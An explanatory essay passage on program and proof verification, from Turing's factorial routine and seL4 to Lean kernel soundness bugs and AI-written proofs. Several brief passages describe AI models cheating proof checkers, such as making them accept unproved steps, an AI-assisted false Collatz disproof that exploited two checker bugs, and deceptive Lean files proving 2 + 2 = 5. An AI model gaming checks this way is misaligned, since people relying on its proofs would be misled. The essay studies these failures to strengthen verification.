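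The proof starts from an approximate solution found by computer. Like the substitution check that failed on the two equations, it uses the residual, but it also bounds how much the equations can magnify the residual, because a small residual alone doesn't guarantee that an exact solution is nearby. To get this bound, the paper splits the relevant operator, which takes the place of the matrix, into a well-behaved part and a remainder that a finite matrix can approximate. Interval arithmetic then bounds both the error of that approximation and the residual. If the residual is small enough given the possible magnification, an exact solution must lie near the approximate one.

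These bounds are the authors' own check on their work. Independent confirmation would require someone outside the team to examine the mathematical argument and verify the computation separately, as Immler did for Tucker's.

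## Proving the program correct

Immler's proof covers every rectangle his program might start from, so nobody has to look for programming mistakes in each new result. Testing the program on many rectangles could not have ruled out mistakes on the rest.

Dijkstra's *On the reliability of programs* uses a multiplying circuit to show why testing every input is impractical. His university's computer stored numbers in 27 binary digits, so its multiplication instruction could receive 2⁵⁴ different pairs of numbers. At 2¹⁴ (about 16,000) multiplications a second, trying every pair would take 2⁴⁰ seconds, or over 30,000 years.

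The machine must be able to do all of those multiplications correctly, even though it would perform only a tiny fraction of them in its working life. A programmer who writes x × y doesn't know which values x and y will have, and can ignore the values only if the instruction works for all of them. Dijkstra concluded that testing is a good way to show that a program has bugs, but can never show that it has none.

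Someone who looks inside the mechanism needs far fewer tests. Take a circuit that adds two 27-digit binary numbers, which again has 2⁵⁴ possible inputs. Suppose it has 27 cells, one for each column, and each cell adds two digits and the carry from the column before. A cell has only eight possible inputs, so 216 tests cover all the cells. If every cell passes and the wiring between them matches ordinary column addition, every sum must be right. Dijkstra wanted programmers to write programs whose structure allows this kind of reasoning, and saw no reason why the number of tests needed could not eventually fall to zero.

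He also pointed out how reliable the parts of a large program have to be. If a program has N parts and each is right with probability p, the whole program is right with probability at most pᴺ. With a thousand parts that are each 99 per cent likely to be right, the program has about one chance in 23,000 of being right. A reviewer who catches 60 per cent of the errors would raise each part's chance to 99.6 per cent, but the whole program's chance would still be less than 2 per cent. The formula assumes that mistakes in different parts are independent. If they tend to occur together, perhaps because one programmer misunderstood something, the chance of a faultless program is higher, though it may still be poor.

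### Turing's factorial routine

In 1949, Turing showed what a proof about a program might look like. He presented a three-page paper, *Checking a Large Routine*, on 24 June at the conference that inaugurated Cambridge's EDSAC computer, according to the Turing Archive's *AMT/B/8*. He compared checking a program to checking a long addition. If the sheet shows only the final total, the checker has to redo the whole sum because of the carries, but if it also shows the total of each column, he can check the columns separately. Turing wanted programmers to write down what should be true at various points in a routine, so that someone else could check these statements one by one.

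His example calculates n!, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n, using only addition. The version in Filliâtre's *Proof from Turing's Checking a Large Routine (1949)* amounts to this:

1. Set r to 0 and u to 1.
2. If r equals n, stop. The answer is u.
3. Copy u into v, then add v to u, r times over.
4. Add 1 to r and go back to step 2.

For n = 3, the routine reaches step 2 four times:

| r | u | n − r | What step 3 does to u |
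|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 | nothing to add, so u stays 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 |
| 3 | 6 | 0 | the routine has stopped, with the answer 6 |

In every row, u equals r! (mathematicians define 0! as 1). This is an *invariant*, a statement about a program's variables that is true each time the program reaches a given point. The table covers only the case where n is 3. To prove the invariant for every n, one has to show that it is true on the first arrival at step 2, and that if it is true on one arrival, it is true on the next. It is true on the first arrival because r is 0 and u is 1. After that, step 3 adds r more copies of r! to the one already in u, which makes (r + 1) × r!, or (r + 1)!, and step 4 raises r by one, so u equals r! again. Since the routine stops only when r equals n, its answer must be n!.

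Step 3 is itself a loop and needs its own invariant. Filliâtre uses a counter s, which starts at 1 and goes up by one with each addition. The invariant is that u equals s × r!. The additions end when s reaches r + 1, so u is then (r + 1) × r!, as the main argument requires.

The argument so far shows only that the answer is right if the routine stops. To show that it does stop, Turing used a quantity that keeps decreasing. For the main loop, n − r is enough. It starts at n and falls by one on every pass, and the loop ends when it reaches zero, so there are exactly n passes. The inner loop has a similar countdown.

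Turing's paper had little influence at the time. Wiedijk (2016), in *A large routine*, reports that at the conference the physicist Douglas Hartree objected to Turing's calling the proof inductive, an objection Wiedijk finds absurd. The published paper contained several transcription errors, and a corrected version did not appear until 1984.

### Hoare's notation

In 1969 Tony Hoare developed a logic for this kind of reasoning. In the notation most people now use,

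{P} C {Q}

means that if P is true before the command C runs, and C finishes, then Q is true afterwards. Hoare's rule for a loop says that from

{I and B} C {I}

one may conclude

{I} while B do C {I and not B}.

Here C is the body of the loop, B is the condition for repeating it, and I is the invariant. If one pass never makes I false, any number of passes leaves it true, and when the loop ends B must be false. In Turing's routine, I is "u = r! and r is at most n", and B is "r is less than n". At the end r is at most n but not less than n, so r equals n and u equals n!. The rule covers only loops that finish, so Turing's decreasing quantity is still needed.

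A proof can fail because the invariant is too weak. For example, "u is at least 1" is also true on every pass, but it implies nothing about factorials. Choosing a useful invariant takes some understanding of why the program works, while checking one is mostly routine. With verification tools such as Dafny (a programming language) and Verus (a verifier for the language Rust), the programmer therefore writes the invariants and the specification next to the code, and software tries to prove that the code satisfies them. The specification usually has a *precondition*, which the input must satisfy, and a *postcondition*, which the output must satisfy.

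### A compiler and a kernel

Proving a factorial routine correct takes a page. CompCert, a compiler for the language C that Xavier Leroy and his colleagues developed in France, took about three years of one person's work. They proved, roughly, that the machine code CompCert produces does what the C program prescribes. Leroy reported in 2009 that the program and its proof came to 42,000 lines in the proof assistant Coq, now called Rocq, about three quarters of them proof.

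In 2011 Xuejun Yang, John Regehr and two colleagues at the University of Utah published an unusually good test of whether this effort had been worth it. Over three years, they generated random C programs, compiled each with several compilers, and looked for differences in what the compiled programs did. They reported more than 325 new bugs to compiler developers. Every compiler they tested sometimes crashed and sometimes silently produced wrong code.

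CompCert also had wrong-code bugs, but they were in parts that the proof did not cover, such as the stage that first interprets the C text. The Utah group found none in its middle stages, where all the other compilers had them. After Leroy extended the proof to more of the first stage, about six years of processor time spent on testing found no wrong code from CompCert. This does not show that no bugs remain, but the same test had found wrong-code bugs in every other compiler.

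Proving the seL4 kernel correct took much more work. A kernel is the core of an operating system and controls what every other program may do. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and his colleagues in Australia announced a proof that seL4's 8,700 lines of C meet their specification. The proof was about 200,000 lines long, or 23 for every line of C. It took about 20 person-years. The team attributed 11 of these to seL4 itself and the rest to tools and methods that others could reuse. Testing and early use of the C code had revealed 16 defects, and the attempt to prove it correct revealed another 144.

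Twenty person-years of work might be reasonable for a kernel that runs on many devices for many years, but few programs could justify that much. Anyone who later changes the program may also have to repair the proof.

### Proofs that nobody reads

Probably nobody will ever read all 200,000 lines of the seL4 proof. In the 1970s, DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* that because people would not read such proofs, program verification was "bound to fail in its primary purpose" of increasing people's confidence in software. Their better-known 1979 article has the same title.

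DeMillo and his colleagues argued that a published proof is not enough to make mathematicians believe a theorem. Other mathematicians read the proof, referee it, explain it to each other, find simpler versions, and use the theorem in their own work, and they find errors along the way. Proofs about programs get none of this attention, because the theorems are long, messy and of no interest to anyone who does not use the program. They imagined a programmer who submits 300 lines of code and comes back hours later to find the word "VERIFIED" followed by a 20,000-line proof.

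This is close to the sceptic's claim that only a person's check counts, except that a community does the checking instead of a single reviewer. Some of their own examples are evidence against it. Alfred Kempe published a false proof of the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough for any map, in 1879, and it was accepted for eleven years. American and Japanese mathematicians reached contradictory results about the same object, exchanged proofs, and could not find a mistake in either. A third group then supported the Americans. Expert reading is a valuable check, but it is slow and sometimes fails.

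A proof assistant checks every step by rule, however dull the theorem is, and the program that does the checking can be quite small. DeMillo and colleagues anticipated this argument and objected that the person guiding such a system would still make mistakes that no community would catch. The assistant does reject mistakes in the reasoning, though it can't detect that the person has stated the wrong theorem. Their prediction about confidence also looks wrong after the Utah experiment, in which outsiders who had not read the proof of CompCert found good evidence that the proof had prevented bugs.

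DeMillo and his colleagues were right that people still have to read something. The specification of seL4 was about 4,900 lines long, more than half the length of the C code, and someone has to judge whether it describes the kernel that users want. DeMillo's group thought this step could never become formal, because people know a program's purpose only informally and so have no exact statement to compare the specification with.

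### Where the proof ends

In 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer objected that program verification cannot guarantee what a running program will do. He argued that a proof can establish a theorem about an algorithm, which is an abstract object, but a running program is a physical process. Many computer scientists were furious, though few would have claimed that a proof could rule out a hardware fault.

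Turing's routine illustrates Fetzer's point. Filliâtre's proof is about whole numbers of any size, but Wiedijk argues that Turing probably had the Manchester Mark 1 in mind, which stored numbers in 40 binary digits. The largest factorial that fits is 14!, so for n = 15 the machine would drop the leading binary digit of 1,307,674,368,000 and store 208,162,740,224, even though the proof contains no mistake.

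The usual remedy is to make the mathematical description more like the machine. For Turing's routine, one would add the precondition that n is at most 14 and prove that no sum exceeds 40 digits. The seL4 proof originally assumed that the C compiler was correct, and in 2013 members of the team removed that assumption by showing that the compiled code matched the C. Some assumptions about the hardware always remain, and a defective chip can violate them. A proof about a program therefore shows that the program meets its specification only if the machine behaves as described.

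Such a proof still has value despite Fetzer's objection, but the objection is a good reason to keep testing. A test covers only a few inputs, but it runs the program on the real machine, with the real compiler and everything else the proof assumes is correct.

In a 2017 study, Pedro Fonseca and his colleagues examined three distributed systems, programs that run on several computers and have to stay consistent even when messages get lost. All three came with machine-checked proofs. By reading and testing the code, the group found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or gave clients wrong results. They found none in the protocols, the rules by which the computers coordinate, although protocols are a common source of bugs in unverified systems. Most of the bugs were where verified code met unverified code, such as the routines that read from the network or the disk. A few were in the specifications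 and the verification tools. One tool could report that a proof had succeeded when the prover had crashed.

These assumptions involved only a small part of each system's trusted base, so Fonseca's group could write tests aimed at that part. The tests detected 13 of the 16 bugs automatically. Testing is much more practical when a proof has already covered the rest.

### When an AI system writes the proof

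Proofs have been rare because they take so much work, but AI systems are quickly reducing that work. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, gave nine models thousands of specifications and asked them to write a program and a proof that it met the specification. The share of tasks solved by at least one model was 82 per cent in Dafny, 44 per cent in Verus and 27 per cent in the proof assistant Lean. The best single model in each language solved about 68, 31 and 18 per cent. They also used a program to search the answers for cheating, such as a command that makes the proof checker accept a step without proof.

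Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *VeriContest*, collected 1,006 programming-competition problems and tested models on each stage of the work separately. The best model, GPT-5.5, wrote correct Rust code from the problem's description 97.51 per cent of the time. It wrote an adequate specification 57.16 per cent of the time. Given the specification and the code, it found a proof 13.82 per cent of the time. It completed all three stages on 6.76 per cent of the problems.

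Within months, proofs at this scale no longer seemed to be the main obstacle. In *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026) translated an earlier, 1,007-problem version of the benchmark into 1,325 theorems in Lean. Agents running Claude Opus 5.5 proved all of them in about 35 hours for $1,792, typically $1.20 each. This result is not directly comparable with GPT-5.5's, because GPT-5.5 had one attempt at each proof in Verus, while each agent had up to three hours and 40 official submissions and could test drafts in Lean without limit. Serbanuta and colleagues also built the verifier they were reporting on.

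Still, a dollar or two per proof is far less than twenty person-years, though the programs are also very different from seL4. The longest reference solution in VeriContest has 334 lines, and each solution stands alone, while the parts of a kernel constantly affect each other. The result suggests that the labour of writing a proof is no longer a serious objection to verifying short programs with a good specification, but it does not show that an AI system could verify a kernel cheaply.

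Serbanuta and colleagues started with good specifications but had to restate each one as a theorem for their own tool. They used tests to confirm 658 of the 1,007 restatements. For most of the others, they relied on an AI agent to compare the new version with the old. They reviewed only a sample of 40 from two groups totalling 178 specifications and found no errors, but nobody directly checked whether the new theorem meant the same as the original specification for more than a hundred problems.

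### Specifications that are too weak

Suppose someone asks for a program that returns the largest number in a list. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a postcondition that requires only that the result is not negative. A program that always returns 0 satisfies it, so the proof that the program meets its specification is valid, even though the program returns 0 instead of 7 for the list 5, 3, 7.

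Mistakes of this kind can get past experts. In VeriContest, a coding agent wrote most of the specifications and people reviewed them. In one problem, the program must return the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list, or −1 twice if the number is missing. The original postcondition also allowed −9 and −8. Xie and colleagues found this error by turning postconditions into small programs and checking whether the programs rejected wrong answers. The method exposed 60 incomplete postconditions, about 6 for every 100 problems. It worked for only 85 per cent of the postconditions, and like any test it could miss faults that none of the wrong answers revealed.

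Bursuc and colleagues inspected a small random sample of their successes by hand. About 9 per cent of the specifications were too weak, and another 15 per cent were poor translations from another language. The proofs were valid, but about a quarter did not prove what the original task intended.

It is hard to measure how well AI systems write specifications, because the measurement often requires proofs. *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested specifications for 164 simple problems by asking a model to prove that each one accepted a set of right answers, and then checking whether it also accepted wrong ones. Among the models that wrote specifications, Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored highest, at 28.05 per cent, and the lowest score was 1.22 per cent. But even when experts had written the specifications, the strongest prover could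 prove that all the right answers were accepted for only 30.49 per cent of them. The difficulty of the proofs therefore probably limited the best score more than the quality of the specifications did.

Vempaty and colleagues found that a verifier can accept a program while proving little about its results. They reproduced an existing method in which a model writes a program in Dafny and software then translates it into Python. On one set of simple problems, Dafny accepted 99.1 per cent of the programs. Of those accepted, 94.7 per cent had no postcondition at all, so Dafny had confirmed little more than that they were well formed and would finish. Only 1.9 per cent had a postcondition that referred to a definition in a separate specification, though Vempaty and colleagues stress that a postcondition without such a reference can still be meaningful. Most of the programs were right, but the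 evidence for this came from tests, which 92.6 per cent of all attempts passed, and not from the proofs.

They also tested their own system, which requires a reference to a separate specification. Of the Rust programs it had fully verified, 11 per cent failed hidden tests on one set of problems and 15 per cent on another. Weak specifications are one likely cause, but errors in the translation to Rust or in the tests could also explain some failures.

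A specification can also fail by excluding inputs that the program has to handle. *Beyond Type-checking* (Nair, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example whose postcondition accepted every right answer in the tests and rejected every wrong one, but whose precondition no required input could satisfy. Any program meets a specification that applies to no inputs. Nair and colleagues built the example deliberately, so it doesn't show how often models make this mistake, but a benchmark that tests only postconditions would give it a perfect score.

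If one AI system writes both the program and the specification, it may misunderstand the request and make the same mistake in both, and the proof will then succeed despite it. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) tested a related case by giving models a written requirement and code that might not meet it. When the code was wrong, the models sometimes wrote specifications that followed the faulty code or were too weak to reveal the mismatch. More elaborate prompts did not fully solve the problem. To catch such a mistake, someone has to compare the specification with the original request, preferably before seeing the code.

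## Proofs checked by a small program

Proof assistants accepted the proofs about CompCert and seL4, but this is good evidence only if proof assistants reject bad reasoning. The checkers therefore need checking too, though this regress is less troubling here because one program can check proofs of any theorem. Such a proof, called a *formal proof*, is a certificate written in a fixed logical language so that a program can check each step by rule. Other certificates, such as Cole's factors and a two-colouring, each need their own kind of checker.

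### One derivation accepted, another rejected

Suppose a very simple checker has two rules for adding whole numbers:

- Rule A: for any number x, one may write x + 0 = x.
- Rule B: from a line x + y = z, one may write x + y′ = z′, where y′ and z′ are the next numbers after y and z.

Definitions make 1 the next number after 0, 2 the next after 1, and so on. Every line of a proof has to name a rule and any earlier lines it uses.

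| Line | Statement | Reason given | What the rule produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 + 0 = 2 | rule A, with x = 2 | 2 + 0 = 2 |
| 2 | 2 + 1 = 3 | rule B, from line 1 | 2 + 1 = 3 |
| 3 | 2 + 2 = 4 | rule B, from line 2 | 2 + 2 = 4 |

The second and fourth columns match on every line, so the checker accepts the proof. If someone changes line 3 to 2 + 2 = 5, the checker applies rule B to line 2, gets 2 + 2 = 4, and rejects the proof because this result doesn't match line 3. It would also reject the true statement 2 + 2 = 4 if the reason given were "rule A", so a rejection doesn't show that a statement is false.

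This checker can be so short because it only substitutes symbols and compares them. It checks the three lines the same way whether a mathematician, a search program or an AI system wrote them.

Real proof assistants have more rules, for phrases such as "for every" and "if … then", and a serious theorem may need many millions of steps. People give commands such as "simplify this equation", and the assistant's automation generates the steps. The automation is large and may have bugs, but *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026) explains that nobody has to trust it, because the *kernel*, the small part of the assistant that applies the rules, rejects any invalid proof the automation produces.

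### Two designs

In the 1970s Robin Milner and his colleagues at Edinburgh built a proof assistant called LCF, in which a theorem is a type of data that only the kernel can create. One kernel function might take the theorem 2 + 1 = 3 and return the theorem 2 + 2 = 4. Other parts of the program can call such functions, but the programming language rejects any code that would create a theorem without them. HOL Light, a later assistant of this kind, has a kernel of fewer than 500 lines.

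An assistant built this way can discard each step as soon as the kernel has performed it. This saves a lot of memory, but an outsider who doubts the result can usually check it only by running the same software again.

The Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn had taken another approach in the late 1960s with his system Automath, which kept the whole proof. Anyone could then write a separate checker and run it on the stored proof. Rocq and Lean each have their own kernel, but like Automath they also produce a complete proof that other programs can examine.

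Stored proofs can now be very large. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture connected with prime numbers. He had found the proof with the help of the AI model Claude. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) provides the exported proof as a file of about 62 gigabytes. Nanoda, an independent checker written in Rust, accepted it in 28 minutes on a machine running 80 threads.

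### The four-colour theorem

Kempe's false proof of 1879 contained the main idea of the correct one. Suppose that some maps need five colours, and take one with as few countries as possible. If it has a country with only three neighbours, we can shrink that country to nothing, colour the smaller map with four colours, then put the country back and give it a colour that its neighbours don't use. The original map then needs only four colours, so a smallest counterexample cannot contain such a country. Mathematicians call a pattern *reducible* if an argument like this rules it out.

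Every map has a country with five neighbours or fewer, so Kempe only had to show that each of these cases was reducible. His argument for five neighbours was wrong.

Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken, at the University of Illinois, replaced the five-neighbour case with a long list of larger patterns. They had to show that every pattern on the list was reducible and that the list was *unavoidable*, meaning any smallest counterexample would contain at least one of the patterns. In 1976 they used over a thousand hours of computer time to check reducibility. For each pattern, a program went through the ways of colouring the ring of countries around it and tested whether the colouring could extend to the inside, if necessary after swapping some colours.

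Appel and Haken did the second task largely by hand. They gave each country a charge of 6 minus its number of neighbours, which by Euler's formula makes the total charge 12 for any map. They then moved charge between countries according to fixed rules, without changing the total, so some country must end up with a positive charge. They showed that wherever this can happen, one of their patterns is nearby. According to a history quoted by Paulson (2023) in *When is a computer proof a proof?*, this meant examining about ten thousand neighbourhoods. Appel's 13-year-old daughter did much of the work. Paulson remarks that people worried about errors in the program but not about errors in this work done by hand.

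They may have worried about the wrong part of the proof. Around 1981 Ulrich Schmidt checked about 40 per cent of the unavoidability argument for a thesis and found a significant mistake. Appel and Haken corrected it and several other errors in a book published in 1989.

Paulson gives the length of the list as 1,936 patterns, while others give 1,834. The numbers appear to come from different versions of the proof. Appel and Haken had 1,936 patterns when they announced the proof in 1976, but had dropped some unnecessary ones by the time they published the details in 1977. They later shortened the list to fewer than 1,500.

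In the 1990s Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas tried to verify the proof of the four colour theorem, gave up, and wrote their own. It used the same method with only 633 patterns, and a computer also handled the unavoidability part. Readers still had to trust their programs.

Georges Gonthier of Microsoft Research removed this need in 2005, working partly with Benjamin Werner. He used the proof assistant Coq, now called Rocq, to write a program that tests for reducibility and to prove that any pattern it passes is reducible. He then had Coq run the program on all 633 patterns as part of the proof. The whole formal proof was about 60,000 lines long and covered the hand arguments as well as the calculations.

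Someone who trusts Coq doesn't have to read Gonthier's proof of the four-colour theorem, but does have to read his definitions of a map and of neighbouring countries. If countries counted as neighbours whenever they touched, a pie cut into five slices would need five colours, because all the slices meet in the middle. Gonthier's definition therefore ignores points where more than two countries meet. Philosophers have argued since 1976 about whether a proof that no person can read through gives mathematical knowledge, but they agree on what the theorem states.

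### The Kepler conjecture

In 1611 Johannes Kepler suggested that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the way grocers stack oranges, which fills about 74 per cent of the space. Thomas Hales and his student Samuel Ferguson announced a proof in 1998, with about 300 pages of text and some three gigabytes of computer programs and data. They showed that a denser packing would have to contain a cluster of spheres in one of several thousand arrangements, each described by a graph. They then used a computer to rule out each arrangement.

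The *Annals of Mathematics* gave the proof to twelve referees. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es correcta* recounts that after four years they were "99 per cent" certain it was correct. They had made many spot checks and found no serious fault, but the editor told Hales that the referees could not certify the whole proof and never would, because they had run out of energy. The journal published a shortened version in 2005, and the full proof appeared elsewhere in 2006.

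Hales had already decided to have a machine check his proof. According to *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2015), he announced the project, which he called Flyspeck, in January 2003. A conference in Hanoi in 2009 turned it into a large international collaboration. He had estimated the project would take about twenty person-years. The team finished in August 2014, and the paper has 22 authors.

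Much of the early work went into rewriting the original proof. *A revision of the proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2009) describes that proof as a long mathematical text with three major pieces of computer code, lists corrections to it, and reports that Tobias Nipkow had formally proved that the list of graphs was complete.

The main formal argument takes about five hours to check on an ordinary processor. It reduces the conjecture to three claims that need heavy computation. One is that the list of graphs is complete, and the others concern the inequalities that rule the graphs out. Checking the hardest set of inequalities took about 5,000 hours of processor time. The team proved the claim about the graphs in the proof assistant Isabelle and most of the rest in HOL Light, so no single kernel accepted the entire proof. A person had to make sure that the claim proved in Isabelle was the one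 that the HOL Light proof relied on.

Flyspeck took far more human labour than refereeing the paper did, but it produced a check that covers every step and that anyone can repeat without asking twelve experts to spend another four years refereeing.

### What a reader still has to trust

The trusted base for a theorem that Lean has accepted is shorter than the proof, but it has several parts:

- the statement of the theorem and every definition it uses
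- the logic, which must not allow a proof of a contradiction
- the kernel, which must apply the logic correctly
- the compiler and other software that the kernel runs on, and the hardware
- any additional assumptions in the proof

Lean's reference manual explains how to check a theorem for additional assumptions, using a command that lists the axioms, or unproved starting points, on which the theorem depends. Three axioms are standard. Another entry appears if the author left part of the proof unfinished, and any unfamiliar name means that someone has added an axiom.

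Another entry in the list of axioms shows that a proof used compiled code. Lean's kernel normally works out a calculation slowly by its own rules, but a user can tell Lean to compile the calculation, run it and accept the answer, which means the compiler must be trusted too. The security company Trail of Bits exploited this option in *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026). By definition, extracting one byte from a position far beyond the end of a text gives nothing, but the compiled code returned the whole text. The researchers could therefore prove that the same extract was both empty and not empty, and from this contradiction they derived Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. The kernel itself had no bug, and anyone who checked the list of axioms would have seen that the proof relied on compiled code.

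The software beneath the kernel can also have bugs. kirancodes.me's *who watches the watchers* describes an AI agent that ran more than 105 million tests on a compression program written and verified in Lean. It found no memory errors in the verified code but found one in the runtime, which every compiled Lean program relies on.

### Bugs in kernels

A kernel is a program, and people have found bugs in most of the well-known ones. Matthieu Sozeau and colleagues wrote in 2020 that a critical bug had been found in Coq about once a year. In 2015 Ondřej Kunčar and Andrei Popescu showed that Isabelle would accept a type and a constant whose definitions depended on each other, which led to a contradiction. They proposed a stricter rule that prevents this.

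Several bugs in Lean became known in the summer of 2026. According to Lean's release notes for version 4.32.1 (2026), Patrick Hulin found one in July with the help of the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol. A Lean file can contain programs that run while Lean is processing it, and such a program could have used the bug to make the kernel accept any statement. People could already use such programs to cheat in cruder ways, so Lean's developers recommend that anyone who suspects dishonesty use a tool called comparator, which this bug did not affect.

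Comparator did not protect against the next bug. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published what appeared to be a disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture is that if you take any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will always reach 1. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's file to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it. The developers had a fix ready within an hour, according to *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

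The fault was a missing check. When someone defines certain complicated types of data, the kernel makes a simplified copy of the definition and checks that. If none of the definition's components used a parameter, the parameter disappeared from the copy, and the kernel never checked what the user had put there. An invalid expression in that place could lead to a contradiction. Lean's usual interface would have caught the expression before it reached the kernel, so a mathematician would have run into this bug only by sending the definition directly to the kernel.

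Kumar's file had also passed a slightly out-of-date version of nanoda. Nanoda did check the expression that Lean's kernel had skipped, but it had an unrelated bug, fixed only a week earlier, and the false proof exploited both bugs. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the AI model had seen the report of the nanoda bug.

Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* gives the usual argument for having several kernels, that a bug in one is unlikely to be in another. This is roughly right for honest mistakes, because an error in a proof would have to fall into a gap in every checker by accident. The argument is weaker against someone looking for gaps, who can combine one bug from each program, as Kumar's file did. The programs are also not always independent. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel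 because its developers had copied that part of the design. This is a common-cause error, like those in the tables that Vlacq's successors copied.

Still, the file needed two bugs to get past two checkers, and current versions of both reject it. The discovery also prompted a wider search. Lean's notes for version 4.33.0, released in August, list five soundness bugs, including Hulin's and Kumar's, and a possible sixth. Two of the five could get past comparator unless the user also ran an outside checker such as nanoda.

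Paulson, who created Isabelle, said in Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* that he was not gloating over the false disproof, and that for all he knew someone would find a monstrous bug in his own system the next day.

### Proving the checkers correct

Developers can test a checker on proofs whose status they know. The Lean Kernel Arena's *sonanoda* page reports that one experimental checker rejected all 49 bad proofs and accepted 100 of the 102 good ones. Failing to accept two good proofs does not make the checker unsound. But as Dijkstra argued, testing cannot show that a program has no bugs, and the false Collatz proof used a combination that nobody had thought to test.

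The alternative is to prove the checker itself correct. *Lean4Lean* (2024) describes a checker for Lean, written in Lean and proved correct in part. The work had already exposed one soundness bug. By November 2026, two checkers, con-leche and con-ron, had a formal proof that they cannot accept a false proof as long as set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, is consistent. Older versions of both could not handle one definition in the Riemann proof and gave no verdict. A newer version of con-leche accepted the proof in just over three minutes, and the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that con-ron and Lean's official kernel accepted it too.

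The condition about set theory is there because of Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, published in 1931. By this theorem, a consistent system of logic cannot prove its own consistency if it can express ordinary arithmetic and a program can check its proofs.

Gödel coded proofs as numbers, so that a statement about numbers could also be a statement about proofs. He then constructed a statement G that is true exactly when the system has no proof of G. If the system proved G, it could also prove that this proof exists, because checking a proof is only a calculation. That would contradict G. So if the system is consistent, it has no proof of G, which means that G is true.

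One can write out this argument as a formal proof inside the system, with the conclusion "if the system is consistent, then G". If the system could also prove "the system is consistent", it could prove G. But a consistent system has no proof of G, so it cannot prove its own consistency.

Such a proof would not be much comfort anyway. An inconsistent system can prove everything, including that it is consistent.

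A proof that a logic is consistent has to use a stronger logic or an extra assumption, which the reader must then trust instead. In 2006, John Harrison added an axiom to HOL Light and used the extended system to prove the original version consistent. Lean's logic is slightly stronger than ordinary set theory, and any proof of its consistency would require comparable assumptions, which someone who doubts the logic would also have to accept.

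Gödel's theorem has little to do with the bugs of 2026. Lean's developers called the Collatz bug a mistake in the implementation, not a flaw in the logic. The kernel had failed to apply a rule that was clear on paper. A proof that the kernel follows its written rules would have caught the missing check, and Gödel's theorem doesn't rule out such a proof. It only rules out proving, without further assumptions, that the rules themselves can never lead to a contradiction.

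### The statement a person has to read

A perfect checker would still accept a proof of the wrong theorem. In Lean, the natural numbers are 0, 1, 2 and so on, and subtracting a larger one from a smaller one gives 0, so users can prove that n − (n + 1) = 0 for every natural number n. Every function in Lean has to give a value for every input, and the designers chose 0 so that users would not have to prove that b is at most a each time they write a − b.

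Suppose a bank wants to prove that its software never lets an account become overdrawn. A programmer states the theorem as "balance − withdrawal is at least 0" and declares both amounts to be natural numbers. Lean will accept a proof immediately, since no natural number is less than 0. But Lean defines 50 − 80 as 0 for natural numbers, so the theorem is still true if a customer with £50 withdraws £80 and the bank loses £30. The programmer should have used integers, which can be negative, or proved that the withdrawal is no larger than the balance.

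Contradictory assumptions are harder to notice, and a theorem that has them can have any conclusion. Suppose the assumptions imply both A and "not A". For any statement B, "A or B" follows from A. Since "not A" rules out A, B follows.

For example, a proof assistant would accept a proof that if each of five people in a room has shaken hands with exactly three of the others, then everyone in the room is seven feet tall. The proof is valid because no such room can exist. Five people with three handshakes each makes 15, but this counts every handshake twice, so the total would have to be even. Because such a contradiction is easy to miss, a useful precaution is to prove that at least one example satisfies the assumptions, just as one would check that a program's precondition allows some input.

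Definitions can also mislead. If someone redefined 5 as the next number after 3, the earlier derivation would prove that 2 + 2 = 5. Sonny, in *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, built several Lean files of this sort, most of which appear to prove 2 + 2 = 5. Three of them passed every automatic check, including an outside kernel, because their proofs were valid. Only their definitions or types were deceptive, so a reader who checked those would not be fooled.

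It helps if the person who proves a theorem did not write its statement. The statement of the Riemann hypothesis was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, where experts had examined it. The hypothesis is that if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2. The zeta function has no value at 1, but Lean needs one there, as with subtraction, so Mathlib supplies one. The statement excludes 1 so that this supplied value doesn't matter.

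Members of the Lean and Mathlib communities put this statement in a separate file that used only Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that it was exactly what Alpöge had proved. A sceptical reader can trace the definitions in that one line back through Mathlib without reading any of the 17 million lines of the proof.

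## Proof that a computer ran the program it was given

A customer pays a company to run an agreed program on its computers, and days later she receives an answer. Even if the program has a machine-checked proof of correctness, she can't tell whether a chip failed during the run or the company ran something cheaper to save money. She could repeat the run on her own computer, but that would defeat the purpose of hiring the company.

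A certificate, such as a pair of factors, would show that a result is correct, but most programs do not produce one. Someone checking the result can instead ask for evidence that the computer ran the program it was given, whatever the program calculates. This evidence does not show that the program is free of faults, because a company can also prove that it ran a faulty program.

### The sum-check protocol

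In an *interactive proof*, a powerful prover tries to convince a much weaker checker that a claim is true. The checker asks random questions and accepts the claim only if all the answers are consistent. An honest prover can always get a true claim accepted, and no prover can get a false claim accepted except with a small, known probability. The test with secretly shuffled graphs was an interactive proof. Interactive proofs later inspired proposals for debates between AI systems.

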